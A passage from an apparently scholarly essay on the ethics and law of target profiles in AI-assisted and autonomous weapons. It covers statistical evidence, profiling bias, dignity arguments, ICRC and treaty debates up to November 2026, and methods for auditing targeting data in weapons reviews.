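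Some target profiles pass both Thomson's and Enoch's tests. A soldier wears a uniform because he is in the army, and he would probably wear something else if he were a civilian, so a uniform passes both. Living in a district with many fighters fails both, because most people there would have the same address whether or not they fought.

A pattern of phone use can be individualised evidence against one person but not against another. If a courier keeps changing SIM cards because he is a courier, the pattern is individualised evidence against him. Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, to whom SKYNET gave a high score, would have travelled and made calls in much the same way whether or not he belonged to al-Qaeda. The false-positive rate among people in similar circumstances roughly measures this problem. In the earlier prepaid-phone example, it was 60% for migrant workers and 5% for residents,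 so the attribute was far less sensitive to the truth about migrants. The fifth premise is therefore true of some attributes and false of others.

### From punishment to war

The fourth premise is also doubtful, because punishment and killing in war have different purposes. A court punishes someone for a past act, and usually nobody dies if it waits for better evidence. A soldier who holds fire may let an enemy kill someone. Thomson's own account allows for this, because she argues that people need more assurance when they would lose much more by relying on a false belief than by failing to rely on a true one. If the 99 prisoners were about to kill the guard, and the guard could survive only by shooting into the group, few people would demand evidence about each prisoner first.

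That reasoning does not help an officer who is choosing whom to bomb in their homes next week. The person on the list is not about to attack anyone, and there is time to look for more evidence, so the case is closer to a trial.

Enoch and colleagues do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children. One convicts only on the best kind of evidence, while the other is less strict about the kind of evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. They would choose the second, and they call the opposite choice a kind of fetishism. A parent in a besieged city could likewise prefer a targeting system that kills fewer civilians over one that is stricter about the kind of evidence it uses.

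In their view, courts should be wary of bare statistics because convicting people on them weakens the incentive to obey the law. If 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers and the court convicts on that basis, John faces the same punishment whether or not he buys a ticket, so the threat of punishment gives him no reason to buy one. The argument applies well to war. If an army treats every man in a district as a fighter, a man there can no longer protect himself by staying out of the fighting, so he has less reason to stay out.

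Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, though. People can only respond to a rule they know about, so an army could escape this objection by keeping its signatures secret. Enoch and colleagues accept that their account gives no practical reason to distrust statistical evidence where the incentives are absent. But killing a man because of his address seems no better if he never had a chance to learn that his address mattered.

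Another of their points suggests a practical reason to prefer individualised evidence. When a witness turns out to be wrong, people look for an explanation, but when a 70% statistic misleads someone, they can say they expected to be wrong 30% of the time. An army that kills the wrong man after misidentifying a voice on the radio can find out why and correct the fault, but if it killed him because most men in his street were fighters, the mistake does not reveal a fault to correct.

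Lazar (2015) argues that killing an innocent person is worse the likelier it was, when the killer acted, that the person was innocent. In a later paper, he defends applying this principle to intentional killing and distinguishes it from a claim about how much the killer is to blame. If the principle is right, a commander has two reasons to raise the level of certainty required for an attack. If each identification were 98% certain instead of 80%, the expected number of mistaken deaths in 1,000 attacks would fall from about 200 to about 20. Each remaining death would also be a lesser wrong, because the risk that the person was innocent would have been 2% instead of 20%.

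Lazar uses the principle to help explain why killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers. Tadros, in *The Moral Distinction Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, thinks that conclusion is false and prefers a narrower rule about intentional killing by people with just aims. The argument about thresholds does not depend on this comparison, because it requires only that a greater risk of killing an innocent person makes the killing worse, which is hard to deny when the attacker could have reduced that risk.

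On Lazar's principle, though, a 99% probability based on a headcount carries the same risk as one based on an eyewitness. In war, then, the first requirement should be a high probability that the person is a lawful target, estimated for the place where the attack will happen. Individualised evidence is the second requirement, and it becomes stricter the more time the attacker has.

### Who bears the mistakes

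The best-known philosophical defence of profiling is *Racial Profiling* (2004), by Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser, which considers whether police may stop and search members of some racial groups more often. Their defence assumes that group membership correlates with certain crimes, that the extra stops reduce crime, and that the police do not abuse people. They argue that much of the hurt people feel when police stop them comes from racism in the wider society, and would remain if profiling ended. They conclude that the harm added by profiling itself may be small enough for the gain in security to justify it.

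This argument depends on a search doing little harm to an innocent person. As with the infiltrators' accent, it might support brief questioning but not opening fire, because the harm of a mistaken killing does not come from what the killing expresses about society. A decision-support system that used ethnicity to choose whom analysts investigate would fall between the two. Investigation alone does little physical harm, but if officers approve most of the names they receive, being selected for investigation greatly raises a person's risk of death.

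Another objection is that profiling can compound injustice, an idea the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman has developed. Suppose a government drives a minority off its land, and some of the young men join a rebellion as a result. Software then correctly rates people from the lost villages as more likely to be rebels, a correlation the government created by driving them out. Villagers who did not rebel have already lost their homes, and now their origin also makes them more likely to be attacked.

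A rebel shooting at soldiers is dangerous whatever drove him to it, and armies could hardly fight if they had to ignore every fact with an unjust history. These points justify attacking him, but not using the history he shares with his neighbours as evidence against them. Using that history is hardest to defend when the attacking army caused the injustice, as when it orders families to move and then counts frequent moves as a sign of militancy.

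Unequal errors also complicate the choice between two lawful targeting systems, since picking the one that kills fewer civilians assumes that every child faces the same risk. Suppose a city has 100,000 civilians, of whom 10,000 belong to a minority. One system would wrongly kill 30 civilians, spread evenly across the population. Another would kill only 20, but all of them from the minority. Choosing the second system would save ten lives, but it would raise the risk to minority civilians from 3 to 20 in 10,000 while lowering everyone else's to zero. Minority parents could reasonably object that other people's safety came from putting their children at greater risk. The advocacy group Article 36 records a similar complaint about signature strikes, that their categories weaken the protection of civilian men of military age.

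Bolinger (2020), in *The Moral Grounds of Reasonably Mistaken Self-Defense*, denies that a high probability of attack is enough to make mistaken self-defense reasonable. In one of her cases, an extremely reliable source wrongly tells a dignitary that a man called Alishan is an assassin, and she fires a stun gun at him when he comes up to shake hands. In another, a woman withdrawing cash knows that most muggers in the area are black men, and she fires a stun gun at a black man who runs in from the rain and reaches into his pocket for his wallet. The evidence in each case may make an attack seem likely, but neither man could have avoided that evidence without an unfair burden. If people may act on such evidence, the risk of mistaken harm also concentrates on groups that others already suspect.

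She argues that a mistaken defender wrongs nobody only if the other person gave a recognised signal of aggression, such as aiming a weapon. The defender must also have made a reasonable effort to get better evidence and have no evidence that undermines the signal. It must be public knowledge that the behaviour makes people vulnerable to defensive force, and everyone must typically be able to avoid that behaviour without undue hardship. Wearing a hoodie does not count as such a signal because nobody may demand that people give up a harmless culture to be safe.

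Her theory needs adjusting for war. It concerns members of one community, who accept some risk of mistaken harm because the shared rule makes them all safer. Villagers under a foreign army's drones may get no such benefit, and they owe that army much less than they would owe their own community. A foreign force cannot reasonably ask them to stop sharing trucks or answering the phone in the way that a community might ask its members not to wear ski masks in banks.

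### Dignity and systematic killing

Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote his objection that the target has "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". The philosopher Peter Asaro made a related argument in 2012, comparing a decision to kill with a judge's decision, which requires someone to consider the particular case and be able to refuse. He argued that letting a machine make the decision to kill is wrong even if the machine usually reaches the right answer.

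Soldiers, however, have always fired at people they identify only by their uniforms. An artillery crew shelling a trench gives nobody in it a chance to plead, and a sniper may know nothing about a man except the colour of his jacket. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter much whether a machine or a human kills a combatant, and ask whether the same concerns apply to long-distance weapons guided by humans. Heller adds that autonomous weapons do not "decide" anything, because they only carry out targeting rules that people wrote. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) is a reply to Heller.

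Renic and Schwarz concede that a drone pilot and an autonomous weapon may fire the same missile and leave the same burnt bodies. They argue that the autonomous process offends dignity because the software reduces a person to data, compares the data with patterns from other people, and acts on a probability without being able to weigh what that person's life is worth. They consider this especially serious in towns and in counterterrorism, where identifying a target is far more complex than recognising a soldier's uniform. This suggests that the dignity argument depends partly on which attributes the software uses. Unlike a uniform, which indicates that its wearer belongs to an armed force, a score from 80 phone features may have little to do with anything the person chose or did.

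Renic and Schwarz's main argument concerns systematic killing. They say that some of the worst atrocities came from cold procedures that sorted people into categories and spread responsibility across an organisation, although people often blame atrocities on rage. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by counting enemy dead, and soldiers came to regard anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing as a potential enemy. In the later drone programme, an intelligence source said, the person under surveillance was "just a 'selector' to an analyst". Renic and Schwarz place such cases on a spectrum of systematic violence and expressly do not equate them with genocide.

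They explain the effect on the people doing the killing through three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman described in 1973.

- **Authorisation.** Someone in authority approves the violence, so those who carry it out feel less need to judge it. Software can play this part when operators assume that it knows better than they do.
- **Routinisation.** Dividing the work into small technical tasks leaves few moments at which anyone would ask whether the killing is right.
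- **Dehumanisation.** The victims lose their standing as people, and those who kill them lose some of their own capacity for moral choice.

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) takes up this argument and adds a concern about "moral deskilling", the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice.

In all of these historical examples, people applied the crude categories, so the examples do not show that autonomy makes matters worse. They may be more relevant to decision-support systems, where a person still approves each killing but may do so by routine. In an interview with Tank, Schwarz extends the criticism to these systems, including Lavender, whose users reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target. Systematic procedures and routines can also restrain violence, as no-strike lists and the law of armed conflict do. A routine should be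 judged by whether it gives someone the time and information to reject a target.

The most serious reply to both arguments is that a machine that makes fewer mistakes saves lives. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) quotes a summary of the roboticist Ronald Arkin's view that such weapons "wouldn't get angry or scared" or seek revenge. If soldiers wrongly killed 30 civilians in 1,000 attacks and a machine in the same conditions killed 10, insisting on soldiers would mean 20 more deaths. It is hard to believe that those 20 people would accept death so that a human could be the one to kill them. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow also finds an ethical case for autonomous targeting in some settings before he assesses the objection from respect.

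This reply needs evidence that the machine makes fewer mistakes in the place where an army would use it. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, which defends permitting such weapons, says that none should enter service without passing rigorous and realistic tests, which many designs using machine learning would probably fail. A lower error rate also does not guarantee fewer wrongful deaths. An army that makes 100 attacks and picks the wrong person in 10% of them kills 10 people by mistake. If software halves the error rate but lets the army make 1,000 attacks, the army kills 50 people by mistake. Saving lives can outweigh the loss of dignity, but only if fewer people are wrongly killed.

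### Four ethical tests for an attribute

Four tests follow from these arguments.

1. **Relevance to liability.** The attribute must bear on the person's own part in the fighting, such as membership of a fighting force or a hostile act. A correlation with other people's conduct is not enough.
2. **Control.** The person's own choices should have produced the attribute.
3. **Fair chance to avoid it.** People should be able to know that the attribute puts them at risk, and to avoid it at a cost that the attacker may reasonably expect them to bear.
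4. **Burden of errors.** Its mistakes should not fall mainly on one group, especially one that has already suffered injustice.

The second and third differ because people can choose something and still have no fair chance to avoid it. A farmer chose to live on his farm, but he cannot be expected to abandon it when fighters move in nearby.

| Attribute | Relevance | Control | Fair chance to avoid | Who bears the errors |
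|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy uniform | Strong | Full for volunteers, limited for conscripts | Good for most civilians | Medics, people surrendering, civilians in similar clothes |
| Presence in a front-line trench | Strong, with other signs | Usually | Usually | Captives, wounded soldiers, trapped civilians |
| Presence in a home district | Very weak | Some | Poor | Everyone who lives there, especially those unable to leave |
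| Phone contact with a fighter | Weak without content or context | Partial | Poor | Relatives, doctors, traders, journalists |
| Kinship with a fighter | None in itself | None | None | Whole families, often from one clan or ethnic group |

A uniform meets the tests best, though less well for conscripts. A man who faces prison for refusing to serve has little control over what he wears, and on McMahan's view he may not be liable at all. But he really is a member of the army, everyone knows what a uniform means in war, and he can still try to surrender. The tests therefore support using uniforms as evidence, provided that the attacker can recognise surrender and spares medics.

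Whether location is a fair basis for targeting depends on the place. Few people enter a front-line trench by accident, but almost everyone in a residential district is there because they live there. Warning residents to leave does not make it fair for an army to treat everyone who stays behind as a fighter. A warning can make the risk public, but people who are ill, have no transport or care for an elderly parent may be unable to leave.

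People choose some of their phone contacts, but they can't control who calls them. Suppose a rebel commander speaks to 200 people in a month, 20 of whom are fighters. In a city where one person in 1,000 is a fighter, someone who speaks to him is 100 times as likely as the average resident to be one, but 90% of his contacts are still civilians. A system that targeted people for this contact would put at risk any civilian who speaks to him because of work or family. An intercepted order to fire would be much better evidence, because it shows what the caller is doing.

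Kinship fails all four tests, even though it can be a good predictor. If one in ten of the fighters' brothers also fights, a model will learn to give brothers higher scores. Kinship fails Thomson's causal test even when men recruit their brothers, because the recruitment is the cause, and a man who refused to join would still be a fighter's brother. The attacker therefore needs evidence that the recruitment happened.

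An attribute that fails the relevance test should add nothing to the case for killing someone, but it can still count in that person's favour. If a man phones a rebel commander every evening, learning that they are brothers gives an analyst an innocent explanation for the calls. A decision-support system may therefore have good reason to record the kinship, even though it must not count it against him. The other tests help decide how much weight a relevant attribute can carry and how hard the attacker must look for better evidence.

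## Whether autonomous weapons may select people at all

A soldier may lawfully fire at someone because that person wears an enemy uniform. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether an autonomous weapon may do the same. Some hold that no set of attributes is good enough for a weapon that selects people without anyone checking the match first. The dispute does not extend to decision-support systems.

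### The Red Cross case for a ban

The ICRC has called for new treaty rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. Its argument against profiles of people runs as follows.

1. The rules on attacks bind people, so people must judge whether an attack is lawful. A machine may carry out technical tasks, but it may not determine that something is a military objective.
2. Since nobody has to intervene after activation, the user must make that judgement beforehand.
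3. The user does not know who or what will trigger the weapon, or exactly when and where, so the judgement must cover every possible strike and allow for foreseeable changes.
4. Nobody can judge that far ahead unless the target's legal status is likely to stay the same until the strike. A tank remains a tank, but a person's status can change in seconds, and people in war behave in too many ways for a profile to anticipate.
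5. A treaty should therefore ban autonomous weapons that target people and allow others to attack only objects that are military by nature.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts each selection and strike as a separate attack that starts at activation. It compares activation to laying a mine, because the 1996 treaty rules on mines apply several of an attacker's usual duties from the moment someone lays one.

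Judging every possible strike in advance is very demanding. If a weapon picks a lawful target 99% of the time, each strike has a 1% chance of hitting a protected person or object, and 100 independent strikes have about a 63% chance of hitting at least one. This helps to explain why the ICRC would also limit the number of strikes, the area and the duration, and would allow autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. It would require, as far as feasible, that an operator can supervise the weapon and switch it off. The ICRC would separately ban weapons whose effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, which could rule out many that rely on machine learning.

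The proposed ban covers weapons that aim at people directly. It would still allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank and kill its crew, because the tank would trigger the weapon. Existing treaties make a similar distinction. In 1997 most states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, but anti-vehicle mines remain lawful under certain restrictions.

The ICRC argues that states have often banned weapons that were lawful in some uses, and that such bans work best before armies have the weapon, as with blinding lasers in 1995. It does not claim that existing law already forbids every autonomous weapon that selects people. It may be too late to ban these weapons before armies have them. Forces in Libya reportedly used the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a loitering munition, against retreating troops in March 2020, and a UN panel of experts described it as capable of "fire, forget and find". Sari cautions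 that the panel's account does not establish how much of the target selection the munition did itself.

### Who verifies the target

Sari replies that users cannot finish verifying a target before the weapon finds it. Of the four parts of verification, users can finish only the legal characterisation in advance, and only for a category of targets. The weapon then gathers information, checks how well that information fits the profile, and establishes that the object it has found belongs to the category.

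He shows how the division of work differs between the Harpy, which homes on radar signals, and a SPICE-250 bomb that searches an area for several types of military vehicle. His comparison extends to a weapon that searches for soldiers, though he does not analyse one.

| | Harpy | SPICE-250 searching an area | Hypothetical weapon that searches for soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled by people beforehand | That hostile radars are lawful targets, the library of signatures, the certainty required | The types of vehicle, their profiles, the certainty required, the order of priority | That enemy soldiers are lawful targets, the profile of a soldier, the certainty required |
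| Settled by the weapon | Whether this signal matches the library | Whether this vehicle is one of those types, and which vehicle to strike first | Whether this person is a soldier, is not a medic, and has not surrendered or collapsed |
| Evidence used | The hostile signal that defines the category | Learned visual features that stand in for the category | Clothing, equipment, posture and gestures |
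| What can change before impact | The radar may go silent, which aborts the attack | The vehicle may move, so the weapon tracks it | The person may become protected without moving at all |

If people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine, even the Harpy is unlawful, because it makes the final identification itself. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that autonomous weapons are unlawful. Sari rejects the absolute rule because he, like the ICRC and most states, does not accept that conclusion. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" but does not specify what tools they may use to fulfil it. He thinks lawfulness depends on whether the machine can do its part to the standard the law requires of people.

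One objection is that some of the rules seem to require a human mind. Damian Copeland, who has written a book on the legal review of autonomous weapons, points to words such as "doubt" in the presumption of civilian status. Sari replies that a weapon can apply the presumption by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. That works only if its confidence falls when it should. A weapon that has never encountered a particular gesture of surrender may still identify the person making it as an enemy soldier with high confidence. The identification would be correct, but it would not justify attacking someone who is surrendering.

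Sari's position still leaves a large role for people. If operators can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets requires them to take part, other things being equal. He would allow full delegation only if the system can reach the required certainty and the military benefit of using it outweighs the likely harm to protected people.

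Proportionality raises the same problem, because nobody can estimate the harm around a target that the weapon has not yet chosen. The weapon could send its data to an operator, which would slow the attack. It could make the assessment itself, which Sari considers beyond current AI. It could also abort the attack whenever it detects civilians nearby, but this would make it much less useful.

Sari's argument refutes the absolute rule, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a weapon may select people. With the Harpy, people settle the legal question in advance and the weapon only has to recognise a signal. A weapon that searches for soldiers would have to settle a further legal question after activation, because a soldier who surrenders or is incapacitated may no longer be attacked, and either can happen in front of the sensor. It would therefore have to make more of the legal judgement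 than either of his examples, with less reliable evidence. Whether any profile is good enough then depends on how the weapon performs in a particular place, which cannot be determined by logic alone.

### Whether critics set the standard too high

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that the critics misread the law and that distinction chiefly governs attacks, not weapons. The law allows bombs, which cannot tell a soldier from a cleaner, but requires the person who drops one to choose a lawful target and limit the harm. An autonomous weapon that recognizes targets poorly would likewise be lawful in some places and unlawful in others.

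Wood applies this reasoning to soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The law protects those who "clearly" express an intention to surrender, so an attacker does not have to guess at intentions, and he says that machines can already recognise patterns such as laying down arms and raising hands. For the wounded, the test is whether the attacker should have recognised their condition, given the information reasonably available. An infantryman clearing a trench may be able to see that a man is helpless, while a pilot strafing the same trench cannot, and the law does not hold the pilot to the infantryman's standard.

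When fighters don't wear uniforms, Wood would have the weapon treat people as civilians until they take part in the fighting. He thinks software can often detect this from whether people are armed and where they point their weapons, so few protected people would be hit. That seems optimistic for many civil wars, because a man might also point a weapon at looting soldiers to defend his family.

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city. The centre usually contains five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, and stands next to an office building. The attacker can drop a precision-guided bomb, which would kill everyone inside, or send in an autonomous drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone would sometimes mistake a broom for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so Wood expects it to kill three to five civilians. He supposes that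 proportionality would permit up to 20 civilian deaths. Since attackers must minimise civilian harm, he concludes that they would have to choose the drone.

One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally, whereas the drone selects her as a target. Wood answers that the commander aims at the command centre in both cases. The drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense, so any breach must lie in the commander's choice, which reduces civilian deaths.

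This answer is unconvincing about what the target is. The drone fires at the cleaner and leaves the building standing. If a commander sent in soldiers who could not tell a broom from a rifle, with orders to shoot anyone who seemed armed, and they killed the cleaner, few people would call her death incidental. The ICRC and Sari disagree about much else, but both apply the rules on attacks to the particular person or object that the weapon strikes.

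Wood's comparison of the deaths is harder to dismiss. If the bomb were the only alternative, insisting on it would kill several more people for the sake of a legal category. But an army that can fly a small drone into a building may also be able to have an operator look at the picture before each shot. If that is feasible and would spare the cleaners, it would be preferable under both the ICRC's and Sari's readings of the duty to take precautions. The case for the autonomous drone is strongest when jamming or thick walls would cut the link to the operator.

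The result in this example also depends on where the drone is used. Suppose the building holds 60 soldiers and eight civilians, and the drone attacks all the soldiers and four of the civilians. About 94% of the people it attacks are soldiers. On a street with 60 soldiers and 2,000 civilians, the drone might mistake only one civilian in 20 for an armed fighter, but it would attack 100 civilians along with the 60 soldiers, so only about 38% of the people it attacked would be soldiers. Wood would presumably call that use unlawful too, since he expects commanders to know where their weapons fail.

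His own reasoning about surrender counts against the drone. He says that what an attacker must recognise depends on distance and sensors. A drone hovering a few metres from a soldier with raised hands is in a situation much more like the infantryman's than the pilot's. If it can recognise a uniform across a room but not a surrender, the commander who sends it in knows that it may shoot people who have given up. The bomb would also kill everyone inside, but they would have had no chance to surrender to it.

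Wood therefore shows that distinction does not by itself outlaw every weapon that selects people. The most plausible lawful use is on a front line with no civilians and a uniformed enemy, and even there the weapon would need to spare medics, the wounded and those surrendering. The case for a general ban has to rest on a practical judgement that armies would not confine such weapons to the few places where they work. The history of anti-personnel mines supports that judgement. States first tried to restrict where and how armies could use mines, but most later concluded that these restrictions had not protected civilians.

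### American policy

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons that select people. The Department of Defense's main policy on the subject is Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, which Sari quotes, defines autonomous weapons without distinguishing between people and objects as targets. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

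The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before armed forces receive them. These reviews could stop a weapon with a bad target profile, but the word "appropriate" leaves the officials to decide how much human judgement a weapon that selects people would need.

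### The draft rules of June 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiaries. A group of government experts has been working on a draft known as the rolling text. According to Sari, the version of 5 June 2026 covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. It would prohibit some of these weapons and require users to operate the rest in line with the law of armed conflict. It calls for human judgement and control, but not constant direct control.

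The June text addresses target profiles mainly to define which weapons it covers. It covers a weapon even if people define the potential targets or their characteristics in advance, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets". A September 2025 draft defined identification as matching "a person or object" against a predetermined target profile, but the negotiators had dropped that definition by December.

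None of the provisions that Sari discusses lists permitted or prohibited attributes for a target profile, or mentions bias against a protected group. The closest is a provision that a weapon's critical functions should be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Predictability would not prevent bias, because a weapon that always fails to recognize one culture's gesture of surrender is still predictable. A rule against bias would have to require developers to measure errors separately for each group.

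The text's definition of autonomous weapons could create a loophole. Some states worry that it would exclude a system whose operator merely approves whatever the machine proposes. A ban on autonomous weapons that select people would then not cover a system whose operator spends 20 seconds on each name. The phrase "group of targets" creates a similar difficulty. A commander who sent Wood's drone into the command centre could argue that the soldiers inside were a specific group, which would put the drone outside the definition.

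### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The parties to the Convention met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' work. The main proposal, from the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries had asked for 25 days and a draft in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution, which Løvold sees as evidence of broad support for international controls. During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (ICRC, 2026, *Autonomous weapons*).

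The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker mandate. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, an all-night session failed to overcome Russian objections to negotiating a binding treaty. The parties agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names the United States and Israel among opponents of a stronger agreement.

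*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a Swiss foreign ministry statement that calls the mandate "a significant step forward", alongside a news report in which campaigners describe it as the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are fair. After years of discussing what an autonomous weapon is, states have agreed to draft rules for such weapons, but nearly 100 of them wanted a commitment to binding rules and did not get one.

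The talks require consensus, so any party, including the United States or Russia, can block a ban on weapons that select people. Supporters of a ban could instead negotiate a treaty among themselves, as opponents of anti-personnel mines did in 1997 after the Convention had only restricted those mines. Such a treaty would not bind the states that stayed out, which would probably include some of those best able to build the weapons.

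## Reviewing the attributes, labels and data before deployment

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is studying, developing, buying or adopting a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would break the Protocol, or any other rule binding the state, "in some or all circumstances". This examination is called a weapons review.

The duty binds the Protocol's parties. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law extends it to other states, but the United States and Sweden set up reviews in 1974, before the Protocol existed. Researchers know of only about 20 states that hold such reviews regularly. There may be more, since no rule requires states to publish their procedures or findings.

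Reviewers usually judge a weapon by its expected use. For a targeting system, that has to include the place and the population, because a profile that correctly identifies vehicles in an armoured column can misidentify those on a motorway. A useful approval would therefore name the area, the kind of target and the data sources it covers.

An autonomous weapon clearly needs a review under Article 36, since it is a weapon, but it is less clear whether decision-support software does. The ICRC's position paper on autonomous weapons does not cover such software. A state could argue that the software falls outside Article 36 because it injures nobody by itself, while another could reply that a new way of choosing targets is a method of warfare, which Article 36 also covers. The second reading seems better for software that produces names or coordinates for attack, because its errors can kill people,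 as a weapon's errors can. Even a state that prefers the first reading must take feasible precautions, and it can hardly know whether to trust a list of targets without examining how the software makes it.

The ICRC's older guidance on weapons reviews calls for a new review when someone modifies a weapon that has already passed one. Learned software can be modified without changing its code. Retraining on last month's labels, lowering the threshold or connecting a new database can each change who appears on the list, so each should trigger at least a partial review. A weapon that keeps learning after activation could begin to behave differently from the version reviewers approved without anyone deciding to change it. The ICRC warns that such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature, because its user can't predict what it will do.

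### The attribute register

Article 36 does not prescribe a review method. In a sensible audit of a targeting system, reviewers establish which inputs the system uses before they measure its errors. They can begin with a register that lists every attribute and its legal role. The entries below are for an imagined decision-support system that looks for members of an armed group and the buildings they use.

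| Attribute | Legal role | Why it should track a military role or act | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting combat role in the group | Defining | It is itself the ground for attack, but no sensor records it | Analysts must establish it from the other entries |
| Giving orders to fire by radio | Evidential | People who give such orders command fighters | Keep |
| Frequent changes of SIM card | Evidential | Some fighters do it to avoid tracking, and some customers do it to save money | Use only to prompt further inquiry |
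| Sleeping in a certain district | Evidential | No reason apart from what the neighbours do | Drop |
| Work as a medic | Forbids attack unless the medic commits hostile acts | Not applicable | Keep as a veto |
| "Military compound" in a facilities database | Evidential | Soldiers used the site when an analyst made the entry | Keep only with recent imagery |

Reviewers should write down why an attribute would indicate a target before they see how well it predicts one, because people can invent a plausible explanation for almost any correlation afterwards. Reviewers should also ask who else would show the same attribute. The SIM card attribute also fits traders, migrants and journalists, so it can't support an attack.

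The register must include attributes that the software calculates. If one input is a risk score from another agency, the register must also list everything that went into that score. Otherwise a developer could remove home district from the system's inputs, and the system could still use it indirectly through that score.

A weapon that recognises vehicles from camera images has no list of attributes to review, because its inputs are pixels. Reviewers can instead test which parts of an image it relies on by covering them one at a time and checking whether the match disappears. If the software still reports a self-propelled gun when the vehicle is hidden, it is probably relying on the background, such as a muddy field.

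### Checking the labels

A label such as "fighter" is someone's claim, so reviewers need to find out who made it and when, which definition and legal test they used, what evidence they had, and whether independent evidence later confirmed it.

Suppose reviewers draw 200 records labelled "fighter". They find independent evidence of a combat role in 120. Another 30 turn out to describe policemen or clerks, and the only basis for the remaining 50 labels is a high score from an earlier version of the same software. A supplier who counted only the 30 proven mistakes could report that 85% of the labels were correct, but evidence supports only 60%. The 50 unsupported labels need to come out of both the training and the test data, because a model trained on them learns to reproduce the earlier version's scores.

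Two people should check each file separately, without seeing the original label. If they often disagree, they may be using different definitions. For example, one may be applying the ICRC's test of a continuous combat function while the other applies the broader American test. Rechecking won't make the labels consistent until someone chooses which test to use.

The "civilian" labels also need checking. Developers often apply them to everyone no agency has listed as a fighter, so some of the people labeled "civilian" may be unidentified fighters. If so, the model learns to classify similar people as civilians.

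### Finding who is missing, and the cost of finding them

Next, reviewers compare the people in the data with the people who live where the system will operate. They check combinations of attributes as well as overall totals, because a dataset may contain the right number of women and the right number of old people but hardly any old women without phones. For a weapon that recognises objects, the missing examples may be civilian lorries under snow or tractors with unfamiliar trailers.

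Filling such gaps can require watching more civilians, as Bruun and Bo warned. To collect records of 300 deaf people by random sampling in a city where one adult in 200 is deaf, reviewers would have to observe about 60,000 people, nearly all of no military interest. They could find the 300 much faster from hospital files or school registers, but the army would then hold a list of deaf residents. Using volunteers would be less intrusive, but people willing to help a foreign army may differ from those who are not.

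A body separate from the army could hold the personal details, run the tests and give the army only the totals for each group. This would reduce the danger of misuse, though not remove it, if residents had some reason to trust the body. If this is impossible, dropping the attribute seems better than surveilling a whole city to prove that the attribute is safe to use. A force should not be able to justify a mass database on the grounds that its software might otherwise misclassify people.

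### Checking the age of the data

Every entry needs the date on which someone last observed the fact it records. That date may be much earlier than the one in the file, because copying an old record into a new database can give it a new timestamp.

How long a database entry stays useful depends on how fast the fact it records changes. If 2% of the military sites in a database turn civilian each year and nobody rechecks them, about 18% will be civilian after ten years. Runways probably change more slowly than that. If one rented house in ten changes tenants each month, nearly half the entries linking a person to a house will be wrong after six months. Each attribute should therefore have its own expiry date, after which the system cannot use it until someone has rechecked it.

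### Testing for proxies

Reviewers can test for proxies by training a second model to predict the protected trait from the remaining attributes, using a sample of people whose trait they know.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because a model can do well by putting everyone in the larger group. A better measure is how often the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of the minority than to a randomly chosen person outside it. A result of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means the model separates the groups completely. A low result is weaker evidence than a high one because a better model might detect a difference that this one missed.

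The second model shows only that the inputs contain information about minority status. To check whether the targeting system's output reflects that information, reviewers can run the same comparison on the system's scores, using only civilians. If minority civilians score higher than other civilians in 70% of pairs, the system is treating them as more suspicious, even if none of its inputs is labeled as minority status.

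Reviewers then look for the cause by removing one attribute, retraining the system and comparing the new list with the old one. The result below, for night journeys, is invented.

| | With night journeys | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters found | 80 | 78 |
| Minority civilians marked | 300 | 110 |
| Other civilians marked | 200 | 210 |

Removing the attribute takes 180 civilians and two fighters off the list. The attribute mainly marked members of the minority, perhaps because many of them work night shifts.

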